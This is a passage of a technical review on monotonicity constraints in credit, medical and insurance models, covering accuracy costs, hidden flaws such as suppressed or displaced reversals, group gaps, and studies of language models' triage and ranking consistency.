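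If the predicted risk dips exactly at a guideline's threshold for treatment, treatment is a more likely cause than biology or a software fault. Care may also explain the inpatient coefficient in the liver score, since hospital patients are both sicker and more closely cared for, though the service's papers don't include this explanation. Retraining the model on more records of the same kind would only reproduce the pattern. To estimate the untreated risk, researchers need data on similar patients who received different care.

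### Language models in triage

Triage sorts patients by how soon they need care. Most studies of language models in triage measure accuracy, or how often the model's answer matches a doctor's. A model that rated every patient one level too low would have low accuracy but keep the patients in the right order. A model with high accuracy can still place a few urgent patients behind much less urgent ones.

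Triage accuracy varies widely between studies. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models identified every urgent case. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference triage level in 77.3% of answers to respiratory questions and chose too low a level in 4.7%. Neither result shows whether adding a danger sign to a patient's file raises the urgency a model assigns.

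*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ordering test. The researchers wrote 30 cases for OpenAI's consumer health service, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added test results and examination findings. They used 16 variants of each version, changing details such as the patient's race or sex, and collected 960 answers.

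The main result is about accuracy. The service sent 33 of 64 clear emergencies to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. These emergencies came from two scenarios, with 16 answers for each version. The paired versions also show the effect of the added findings.

| Emergency | Rated too low, symptoms only | Rated too low, findings added |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
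| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The service became less likely to recommend emergency care when it was also given blood results confirming diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Across both scenarios, the share of emergencies rated too low was 47% without the added findings and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a clear result here would not be a strict ordering violation, because the ordering does not cover missing test results. The test results in this case also suggested mild ketoacidosis, whereas the symptoms alone could also have indicated a severe case. The lower rating was still a mistake, because ketoacidosis is always an emergency. A proper ordering test would include a full set of test results in both versions and make one version worse.

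The service's crisis alerts failed in a different way. For a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the file listed only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also listed normal blood results. Those results have no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide, so adding them should not have affected whether the banner appeared.

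In other scenarios, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted relative to severity. The patients also differed in age and circumstances, so a stricter test would vary only whether the patient had a method in mind. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Medical Brief, said the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company keeps updating the model.

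### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a nurse and a patient. Each model rated urgency on a five-level scale after the patient's opening complaint and at four later points. The ratings did not get closer to the correct level as the conversation went on, and deleting some of the later exchanges hardly changed how often they were correct.

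When asked to list danger signs, Claude and GPT jointly found an average of 3.8 per conversation in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent, so the models didn't simply miss them. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on, typically by half to five sixths. On 50 of the conversations, each model and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. Agreement with the correct levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was at most 0.30 for the models and at least 0.89 for the clinicians.

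These conversations mix alarming and reassuring answers, so a falling probability doesn't show that any one danger sign lowered the urgency. The more likely fault is that the ratings barely respond to what comes after the opening complaint. A model like that would pass most ordering checks, because those checks allow ties. An auditor of a triage system could require the most serious signs to raise the urgency whenever it is not already at the highest level.

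*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven smaller open models with simulated patients who exaggerated or played down the same symptoms. The models tended to push patients of middling urgency towards the extremes of the scale, whereas Srirag's models had favoured the middle. Since the correct urgency does not depend on how a patient talks, the test is for equal treatment rather than an ordering.

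### Rankings that go round in circles

A hospital could instead show a model two patients at a time and ask who should be seen first. The answers may contradict one another: A before B, B before C, and C before A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted these circles in the answers of three small open models, using emergency department records and applications for homelessness services. Their measure of consistency is

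ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of circles and T_max is the largest number possible. Thirty patients form 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circles. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce about 1,015, for a ζ of about 0.09.

Pokharel and colleagues also compared the final rankings from separate runs, and the results conflicted with the counts of circles within each run. On the emergency records, Llama had the fewest circles but the least stable ranking between runs, while Qwen had the most circles and the most stable ranking. If a hospital checked only one of these measures, its choice of model would depend on which one it checked.

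Neither measure tests whether a model puts sicker patients ahead of healthier ones. A model that always put the healthier patient first would have no circles and a perfectly stable ranking. A circle among three patients contains no ordering violation if none of them dominates another. But if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C, so any circle among the three must put a healthier patient ahead of a sicker one at least once.

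## What enforcing monotonicity costs in accuracy

A monotonicity constraint rules out some of the predictions a model could otherwise make. This can make the model more accurate if those predictions were mistakes, but it stops the model from capturing real reversals in risk.

### When the ordering is true

Suppose borrowers with zero, one and two missed payments have true default risks of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and a model estimates 0.10, 0.15 and 0.11. The last two estimates are in the wrong order, and the total squared error is 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018. Isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 0.13, which reduces the total squared error to 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002.

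Averaging a reversed pair always helps when the ordering is true. Let a and b be the estimates for the lower and higher group, with a > b, and let p and q be their true risks, with p ≤ q. Replacing both estimates with their average cuts the total squared error by

½(a − b)² + (a − b)(q − p).

The first term is positive and the second can't be negative. In the example each is 0.0008, which gives the drop of 0.0016.

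The same holds for any number of cases and ordered features. The projection of a set of estimates is the closest set that respects the ordering, measured by squared distance. If y stands for the original estimates, ŷ for their projection and p for the true risks, then

Σ(ŷ − p)² ≤ Σ(y − p)² − Σ(ŷ − y)².

If the true function is monotone, projecting the estimates onto the set of monotone functions can't increase their squared error, and the further the estimates move, the larger the guaranteed improvement. The proof relies on the fact that any weighted average of two monotone functions is also monotone.

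Other repairs don't have this guarantee. If all three true risks are 0.10 and the estimates are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, the upper envelope from the section on testing raises every estimate to 0.15 and triples the squared error. Constrained boosting also lacks the guarantee, because it grows different trees from the start instead of projecting a finished model. A constrained model can therefore be less accurate than an unconstrained one even when the ordering is true.

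The benefit also shrinks as data accumulate. With enough borrowers in each group, an unconstrained model's estimates settle into the true order without help.

### When the ordering is false

Now suppose the true risks are U-shaped, at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. The closest increasing estimates are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, with a squared error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. More data cannot reduce this error, because every increasing fit has a squared error of at least 0.005.

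An unconstrained model could simply use the default rate observed in each group. With n borrowers per group, the expected squared error of those three rates is

(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16)/n = 0.41/n.

This is below 0.005 when each group has more than 82 borrowers, so the constraint reduces accuracy above that size. With much smaller groups, even a false constraint can improve accuracy, because averaging two noisy rates removes more error than the wrong shape adds.

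### A benchmark on credit data

Few real orderings are exactly true or plainly false, so the loss in accuracy from enforcing them has to be measured. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Petr Koklev measured it for boosted trees on five public credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each of the 15 combinations of dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without on the same data, tuned both with the same search of up to 625 settings, and tested them on the same cases.

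The main measure is AUC, or how often a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. The price of monotonicity is the relative loss:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

A fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.784 is a 2% drop. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the same fall removes about 5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Koklev also compared Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The ranges in the table cover the three libraries, and a negative figure means the constrained model did better.

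| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
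| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints reduced AUC by at most 0.2%. The Lending Club result is the closest to how lenders use a model, because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. The German test set has only 300 applicants, too few to distinguish a small gain from a small loss. For XGBoost, the 95% interval on that test set runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%.

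Enforcing monotonicity reduced accuracy most on the Polish company bankruptcy data. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for about 7,000 training cases. The share of constrained features can't be the whole reason, because it was 64% in the Polish data and 60% in Give Me Some Credit, where the loss of accuracy was negligible.

Another possibility is that some of the Polish constraints are wrong. One requires bankruptcy risk to rise with the ratio of long-term debt to equity. A company that owes more than it owns has negative equity, so its ratio is negative too. If it has long-term debt of 10 and equity of −5, its ratio is −2, while a healthy company with the same debt but equity of 100 has a ratio of 0.1. If the two companies differed only in this ratio, the constraint would prevent the model from rating the insolvent one as riskier. Other ratios in the data can reveal the insolvency,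 but the model has to work around the constraint to use them.

### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income had to mean a higher risk. The reversed constraints reduced AUC by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the intended directions. The Brier score worsened by 11.0%, compared with 3.0%.

Reversing the constraints on Give Me Some Credit raised the loss from 0.2% to 21.2%, which is strong evidence that the intended directions were mostly right. On the Polish data, reversing all 41 constraints made the loss only about 1.6 times as large. The loss should have grown much more if the intended directions had been clearly right, but the 23 unconstrained ratios carry some of the same information as the constrained ones, which may also have limited the increase.

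Reversing all the constraints at once can't show whether each one is correct. In the Taiwanese data, six of the nine constraints concern late payments, and these probably dominate the result. Another requires risk to rise with the customer's credit limit. Banks tend to give higher limits to customers they trust, so the true direction may be the opposite. Koklev also constrained the numerical codes for education and marital status, which treats labels as a ranking. Part of the 0.8% to 1.2% loss on this dataset could come from constraints like these, and a lender could avoid that part by leaving those features unconstrained.

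### Why a ranking can hold while probabilities worsen

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same if a model's probabilities all move closer to the average without changing order.

Suppose 90% of companies have a true bankruptcy risk of 2% and the other 10% have a risk of 30%. A model that predicts exactly these figures has an expected Brier score of about 0.0386. If it predicts 4% and 12% instead, the average prediction is still 4.8% and the ranking is identical, but the expected Brier score rises by about 9%. A bank that only wants to rank companies is unaffected, but one that uses the predictions to set interest rates or capital reserves would badly underestimate the risk of the second group.

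The bank can easily repair this kind of damage by stretching the probabilities back out with an increasing function, which keeps the model monotone.

The Polish models probably had a more serious problem, because the constrained versions also ranked the riskiest companies less well, and rescaling can't fix that. Their PR-AUC, which measures how well a model picks out defaulters near the top of its risk ranking, fell by between 13.6% and 16.4%.

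This barely shows up in ordinary AUC because bankruptcies are rare. The Polish test set has about 148 bankrupt companies and 3,003 solvent ones, so a bankrupt company that falls behind 60 more solvent ones loses only 2% of its comparisons. But if a bank reviews only the 50 riskiest companies, that fall would remove any company from the review. When defaults are rare, a lender should check PR-AUC, or count the defaulters near the top of the ranking, before concluding that a constraint barely reduces accuracy.

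### What the benchmark leaves open

The intervals understate the uncertainty. Koklev resampled the test cases 1,000 times but trained on a single split of each dataset, so the intervals don't include the variation from training on different borrowers.

The two models in each pair also differ in settings other than the constraints. After tuning, the unconstrained XGBoost model for Polish companies had 2,000 trees with up to three levels, and the constrained one had 500 trees with up to six. The comparison is fair for a bank, which would tune whichever model it chose, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints.

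Koklev chose the constraints partly by looking at the training data and left features with mixed evidence unconstrained. The results therefore measure the loss of accuracy from enforcing orderings that the data mostly supported already. A lender that imposes an ordering for fairness, whether or not its data support it, could lose more accuracy.

### Whose estimates change

A constraint can affect some borrowers more than others, which an average loss in accuracy doesn't show. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues compared XGBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints pulled borrowers' estimated risks towards the average, and the estimates for people who later defaulted fell more than those for people who repaid. The researchers think this explains why the constrained model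 was less accurate.

Two of them, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, give more detail in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, an article for a general audience. They write that the loss of accuracy was "in the second decimal", but don't name the measure. If it was AUC, the loss was about 0.01 or more, over ten times what Koklev found on Lending Club loans. The studies may have used different constraints, and Koklev used only three. Some borrowers whom the unconstrained model had rated as safe received higher risk estimates under the constraints, and these were often younger people with higher incomes.

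The explanation for the lost accuracy is incomplete. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and the average estimate is 0.30 for defaulters and 0.175 for everyone else, so the overall average is 0.20. If a constraint moved every estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.20, the defaulters' average would fall to 0.29 and the others' would rise to 0.1775. The defaulters' estimates fall more only because they started higher, and the ranking doesn't change. A uniform pull towards the average could make the probabilities less accurate, but the ranking gets worse only if some borrowers move past others.

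The study concludes that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit, but that depends on where the lender sets its threshold. With the same pull of one tenth, an estimate of 0.31 becomes 0.299, so a lender that refuses everyone above 0.30 would now approve that borrower. But an estimate of 0.095 becomes 0.1055, so a lender with a stricter threshold of 0.10 would now refuse a safe borrower it used to approve. Safe borrowers whose estimates rose could also pay more if the lender sets interest rates by risk.

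The constrained and unconstrained models relied on largely the same features, including loan term, income and credit score. The constraints mainly changed how those features affected individual borrowers.

### Neural networks

Many comparisons of monotone neural networks don't measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing monotonicity, because every model in them is monotone. Sartor and colleagues, for example, compared their own network with other monotone networks and with constrained XGBoost, which was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than theirs on loan defaults. That gap is the accuracy lost by choosing a worse monotone method, though a lender could mistake it for the accuracy lost by enforcing monotonicity.

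The additive networks of Chen and Ye, described earlier, do allow a direct comparison, and the constraints didn't lower AUC on either credit dataset.

Yew Lee Tan's *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* has a larger set of direct comparisons, all on synthetic data. Tan generated histories of 24 periods, such as a borrower's monthly use of credit, and defined five rules for turning a history into a default risk. For each rule, Tan trained the networks on 50,000 histories and repeated every experiment five times. The monotone network's AUC ranged from 0.0004 below to 0.0023 above that of the better of two unconstrained networks.

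This is roughly the result to expect from the projection argument, because under Tan's rules risk never falls as credit use rises. The result shows that a well-designed monotone network needn't lose accuracy when the ordering is true, but real borrowers may not follow such rules. The unconstrained networks matched the monotone one on AUC, so a developer who looked only at AUC would see no reason to add the constraint. But those networks got about 40% of the ordered test pairs wrong, although some of the tests were designed to find violations.

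The constraint helped more when the test data differed from the training data. Tan multiplied every value in the test histories by eight and kept the original outcomes. The monotone network's AUC fell by 0.039, compared with 0.054 and 0.116 for the two unconstrained networks. A simpler monotone model kept its AUC. It used only summaries such as each history's total and maximum, and multiplying every value by eight hardly changes how those summaries rank people.

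### Choosing what to compare with

Tan argues that comparing constrained and unconstrained models is the wrong test for many lenders, because they already use monotone systems and need to know which monotone model is best. In Tan's data, a model limited to five simple summaries of each history had an AUC up to 0.044 lower than a monotone network that learned how quickly old events lose importance. About a fifth of that gap came from the simpler model's activation function. A richer set of hand-made features reduced the largest loss to 0.019. Both AUC losses are larger than any loss from monotonicity in the same study.

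A strict ordering can also reduce accuracy by forcing a lender to drop useful features, such as the trend in credit card use. This loss doesn't appear if the models being compared use the same features. Suppose someone's card use rises from 20% to 50% of the limit. Changing the first month to 50% as well makes the history worse but the trend flat, so a score that penalizes upward trends could improve. Tan excludes such features from the monotone models. On one type of synthetic data, a model that could use them reached an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.846 for a model with a single monotone summary.

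For a lender that still uses a scorecard, switching to constrained trees may improve accuracy. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020), who all worked at the software company Intuit, found that constrained XGBoost beat a traditional scorecard by 7% on the K-S statistic. This statistic is the largest gap, across all score thresholds, between the shares of good and bad borrowers who score below the threshold. The gain reflects the switch from a scorecard to boosted trees as well as the constraints, so it doesn't show that monotonicity itself improves accuracy.

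### Insurance and medicine

All these measurements of the accuracy lost come from lending or synthetic data, so they are a weak guide to insurance and medicine. Sartor and colleagues included a heart disease dataset, but only to compare monotone methods with one another. The revision of the UK liver score cut simulated patient survival by about 5%, but that figure measures how the service allocated livers rather than predictive accuracy, and the revision changed more than one ordering.

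The loss of accuracy could well be larger in these fields, because more of the important features have a U-shaped relationship with risk. Examples are driver age in insurance and potassium level in medicine, which can be dangerously low or high. Constraining such a feature to one direction would add an error that more data can't remove, as in the example with risks of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20. An insurer or hospital can avoid this by leaving the feature unconstrained or by splitting it at the turning point, as Equifax does with credit card use.

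Medical records can also make a correct constraint look harmful. In the pneumonia case, patients with asthma did better because hospitals gave them intensive care. A model required to treat asthma as a risk factor would predict those recorded outcomes less accurately and so score lower on a benchmark. The lost accuracy has no value to a hospital deciding who needs intensive care, because it came from predicting the effect of that care.

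## Flaws that a monotone model can keep or conceal

The pneumonia case shows that a less accurate model can be safer to use, so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to enforce an ordering. Wang and Gupta argue that some orderings express duties to individuals, and that a model should follow these orderings even when the data show the opposite pattern.

### Orderings as duties

Most research on fairness in machine learning sets targets for groups, such as equal approval rates, but Wang and Gupta's rules concern how a model treats each person. They propose that a model shouldn't penalize good attributes and should favour the less fortunate when two cases are otherwise equal. In their everyday examples, a driver who parks illegally for longer shouldn't get a smaller fine, and a babysitter shouldn't earn less for working more hours.

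If a model marks a person down for a good attribute, that person has grounds to object even if the model is accurate. Wang and Gupta imagine a model that learns to score job applicants from past ratings of résumés. If the raters discriminated by age, the most accurate model will penalize long experience. Testing won't expose this, because the test data contain the same biased ratings. A monotonicity constraint removes the penalty for every possible applicant, so it still works when the mix of applicants changes, whereas equal approval rates in the training data may not last.

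In their experiments, respecting these duties usually cost little or nothing.

| Prediction | Features constrained | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 of 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% accuracy |
| Credit card default | 1 of 2 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% accuracy |
| Credit card default | 6 of 24 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% accuracy |
| Success of school funding requests | 2 of 28 | AUC 0.746 | AUC 0.746 |

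Only the credit model with 24 features lost accuracy, making about 70 more mistakes on 6,000 test customers. Wang and Gupta attribute this to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed, but a single split of the data isn't enough to confirm that.

A model can meet a requirement not to penalize an attribute by ignoring it. That is enough when the attribute is an applicant's good grades, but not when it is an illness that makes a patient more likely to die.

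### Suppressed warnings

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients. Of the 900 without asthma, 10% died. Of the 100 with asthma, only 5% died, because they all went to intensive care. Without that care, 20% of them would have died.

An unconstrained model predicts a risk of 10% for patients without asthma and 5% for those with it. If the developer requires that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the closest fit is 9.5% for everyone. The constrained model passes every ordering check, but it still underestimates the risk to patients with asthma by more than half. If the hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, both models would exclude patients with asthma. A reviewer who saw the unconstrained model's 5% would probably ask what had gone wrong, whereas the constrained model's flat curve suggests only that asthma doesn't matter.

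Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, suggest either removing the effect of asthma from the model or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The second option is closer to the truth, but the size of the increase has to come from another source because the records contain no untreated patients with asthma. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason. A developer who had constrained asthma from the start would have had less reason to look for these other reversals.

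The same thing happened with real data on bladder cancer. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied 435 patients from a UK trial. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage but in 28.4% at the next. The researchers trained XGBoost to predict recurrence, with and without constraints on seven features. Without constraints, moving a patient to the next-worse stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases. Adding carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of the disease, lowered it in 90.2%.

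The constraints removed every violation, and AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 for the unconstrained model. But the constrained model hardly used the features whose effects had been reversed. Of its 18 features, carcinoma in situ typically ranked last in importance and stage second to last. Abbas and colleagues consider this correct, because ignoring stage is safer than treating a worse stage as reassuring. Still, a clinic using the model would get almost no warning from a patient's stage. The researchers suspect that sicker patients did better because they received more aggressive treatment, though the trial's data couldn't confirm it.

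Abbas and colleagues found the reversals because they also fitted the model without constraints, which they describe as an afternoon's work. The usual checks had missed the reversals. After rescaling, the unconstrained model's predictions matched the overall observed recurrence rate even though the reversals remained.

A developer who fits both models can check each curve that differs between them against the raw outcomes. For stage, the raw recurrence rates also fell, which suggests that the cause lies in the treatment, the data or the assumed direction. For the number of tumours, the raw rates rose as expected, but the unconstrained model reversed the effect in 19.7% of cases. That looks more like noise in the fit, which a constraint can safely remove.

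### Displacement to another feature

A constraint can also move a reversal from one feature to another. Suppose the hospital records whether patients use an inhaler. Of the 100 patients with asthma, 80 use one, as do 20 of the other patients. Inhaler use is related to survival only through asthma. The developer constrains asthma but not inhaler use.

| Asthma | Inhaler | Patients | Died | Prediction without constraint | Prediction with asthma constrained |
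|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 880 | 10% | 10% | 9.9% |
| No | Yes | 20 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 20 | 5% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Among the 100 inhaler users, 4 patients with asthma and 2 without it died, so the best constrained fit predicts a 6% risk of death for all of them. Adding asthma to a patient's file never changes the prediction, so the model doesn't violate monotonicity. But most patients with asthma still look unusually safe, and so do the 20 inhaler users without asthma, whom the unconstrained model had rated correctly.

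Deleting asthma from the data before training would give exactly the same predictions. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises developers to keep suspect features in the model, let it learn the bias, and then delete or edit those features' curves. In the example, an unconstrained additive model assigns the whole five-point drop to asthma, and deleting that term gives everybody the same risk. Real features often share an effect, so the developer may have to edit several curves.

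In the online discussion that Garve started about monotonicity in InterpretML, one user replied that developers should check for correlated features before training anyway. This helps, but the 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs to check. Checking pairs can also miss a feature that several others predict only in combination.

Abbas and colleagues excluded combined scores that contained stage or carcinoma in situ as a precaution, but 11 unconstrained features remained, and the model recovered its accuracy from them. Their ordering check changed one constrained feature at a time and held the rest fixed, so it couldn't show whether part of the reversal had moved to the unconstrained features.

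Comparing group averages can reveal displacement that individual curves don't show. In the example, the constrained model's average prediction is 6.8% for patients with asthma and 9.8% for the others, although no individual curve falls. Such a gap can have a harmless cause, like a difference in age between the groups, so it justifies investigation but doesn't prove a fault.

### Passing by ignoring a feature

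A constant score has no ordering violations, but its AUC of 0.5 shows that it is uninformative. A model that ignores one important feature is harder to detect because its overall accuracy may not fall, as with stage in the bladder cancer model. Counting how often the output changes can miss this flaw because the changes may be tiny, so an auditor should also measure their size. For example, a credit model in which a second missed payment adds 0.01 percentage points to the predicted risk is monotone, but it is little use to a lender if the real increase is several points.

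### Cases the constraint doesn't cover

Missing values can create false orderings. In the pneumonia records, a zero often means that nobody took a measurement or that staff assumed it was normal. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, which can rise with kidney damage. If a developer requires risk to rise with this measurement, the model can never predict a higher risk for an untested patient than for an otherwise identical tested patient. A healthy result of 15 could therefore raise a patient's predicted risk, and the model would still pass the ordering check. Caruana recommends giving missing values their own code, which takes them out of the ordering.

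A model can also be monotone in a derived feature without being monotone in the behaviour that the feature summarises. Suppose a lender's model must raise its predicted risk as the average length of a borrower's late payments increases. A borrower with one payment 90 days late has an average of 90 days. If a second payment is 30 days late, the average drops to 60 days, and the predicted risk may fall.

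The guarantee applies to a borrower's actual history only if every derived feature is also monotone in that history. *Monotonicity Constraints*, a documentation page for H2O's Driverless AI software, recommends switching off both features that combine several columns and the conversion of numbers into categories. An auditor can test the whole process by adding a late payment to the raw record and recalculating every feature.

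Wang and Gupta note that their method doesn't apply directly to unordered inputs such as addresses, photographs and voice recordings. A model that uses an applicant's address can therefore learn almost any pattern from it, even if every numerical feature is constrained.

### Wrong orderings

Experts looking at the same curve can disagree about which direction it should take. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of additive models. The researchers asked seven data scientists to try it on a loan model. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0% to 3%, levelled off, and fell from 8% onwards.

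Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway. One did so on normative grounds, saying that a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. The other relied on displacement to preserve the effect, expecting features such as the number of open accounts to account for inexperience. One of the other three kept the rise, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

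Software can also choose the wrong direction. InterpretML's function for making a finished curve monotone picks the direction from a correlation unless the developer sets it. If a curve falls as cancer gets worse, the function would probably remove the bumps and leave it falling.

An ordering can also go out of date. Abbas and colleagues took their directions from published risk systems, but the risk tables that most clinicians use predate maintenance treatment with BCG, an immunotherapy for bladder cancer. They cite a study of patients on this treatment, which found that stage and grade predicted progression and death, while earlier recurrences and the number of tumours predicted recurrence. Requiring the risk of recurrence to rise with stage may therefore be wrong for these patients, even though a higher stage is more dangerous overall.

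Some orderings hold only on average. Older pneumonia patients are generally more likely to die, but Caruana and colleagues found an exception among patients with cancer. The combined effect of age and cancer was highest for the youngest of these patients and declined with age, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. An age constraint applied to every patient could suppress this pattern, but the developer could limit the constraint to patients without cancer.

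The right direction also depends on what the model is for. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients over 100 than for those slightly younger. Caruana considers this curve right for insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but would correct it before doctors used the model to choose treatment.

Since accuracy won't always reveal a wrong direction, the developer should record who chose each direction and whether they chose it on empirical or normative grounds. The developer should also record the intended use and the group of people to which the ordering applies.

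### Differences between groups

A monotone score can favour one group on average even when it favours the other in every individual comparison. Suppose a model for funding school projects approves 60% of detailed applications from poorer schools and 50% of those from richer schools. For short applications the rates are 20% and 10%. If 80% of richer schools but only 20% of poorer ones send detailed applications, the overall approval rates are

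richer schools: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%,

poorer schools: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how large such a gap can get:

average for richer schools ≤ C × average for poorer schools.

C is the largest ratio, across all types of application, of a type's share among richer schools to its share among poorer ones. Here C is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the limit is 112%, and a limit above 100% rules nothing out. The result is useful only when the two groups have similar features apart from wealth.

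They also tested constraints on 619,327 real funding requests from schools at four levels of poverty. In a model with 28 features, they constrained the score to rise with poverty and with the number of students who would benefit. The largest gap in favour of a richer group fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. Among requests that had succeeded, it fell from 0.40 to 0.33 points. The gaps were already small, and one constraint acted directly on poverty, the feature that defined the groups. A constraint on missed payments might not narrow a gap between racial groups, and could widen it.

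Calibration needs its own test. A model could overstate the default risk of everyone in one district by 5 percentage points and still be monotone in missed payments. A lender should compare predicted with actual default rates in each group, and separately compare approval rates between groups.

Group results can also show which people a correction affects. When Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to remove the drop in pneumonia risk after age 100, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in their sample, disproportionately women, and two of them went from a correct classification to a false alarm.

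### Fixing one kind of inconsistency

Developers can't build an ordering into a language model as they can into a boosted tree, so they may try to get consistent answers through prompting or training. Fluri and colleagues tested whether improving one kind of consistency improves others. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to restate each forecasting question in its opposite form and answer both versions together. They did this to improve consistency under negation, which requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to one.

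The table shows the share of questions with a large violation. For paraphrasing, rewording a question should not change the answer. Bayes' rule links the probabilities of two related events.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrasing | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
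| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

Both models became more consistent under negation but less consistent under paraphrasing. On Bayes' rule, one improved and the other got worse. GPT-4's increases in inconsistency amount to five cases on each test, out of 104 paraphrasing questions and 51 Bayes' rule sets, and could be chance. A second prompt, designed to make answers consistent across rewordings, failed to do so.

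Fluri and colleagues left monotonicity out of this experiment because the monotonicity questions asked for quantities instead of probabilities. Both models are also now old. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that training a model to pass ordering checks makes it more consistent in general. An auditor can hide some checks from the developer and use them for the final test.

### Evidence for the remedies

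Fitting a model with and without constraints has the most direct support. In the bladder cancer trial, comparing the two fits revealed reversals that hadn't shown up in accuracy, calibration or importance charts. This evidence comes from one dataset, though, and the comparison didn't establish what caused the reversals.

The evidence for editing curves after training comes mainly from users' experience. A physician used GAM Changer to correct a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, for example by flattening a dip in risk between 103°F and 104°F. Wang and colleagues say a large hospital will adapt the edited model, but they don't report whether the edits helped patients. One of the seven data scientists reported that enforcing monotonicity and smoothing small bumps at work had improved accuracy in deployment.

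GAM Changer also saves each edit with a note of the reason. Another participant thought auditors could use this history, but worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted to a model. None of this shows that written reasons prevent wrong orderings.

Comparing constrained and unconstrained models reveals bias in the data only when the bias is strong enough to reverse a curve. Suppose intensive care had reduced the death rate among patients with asthma from 20% to 11%, instead of to 5%. Asthma would then appear to raise the risk from 10% to 11%. The two models would agree, and both would greatly understate the danger of asthma.
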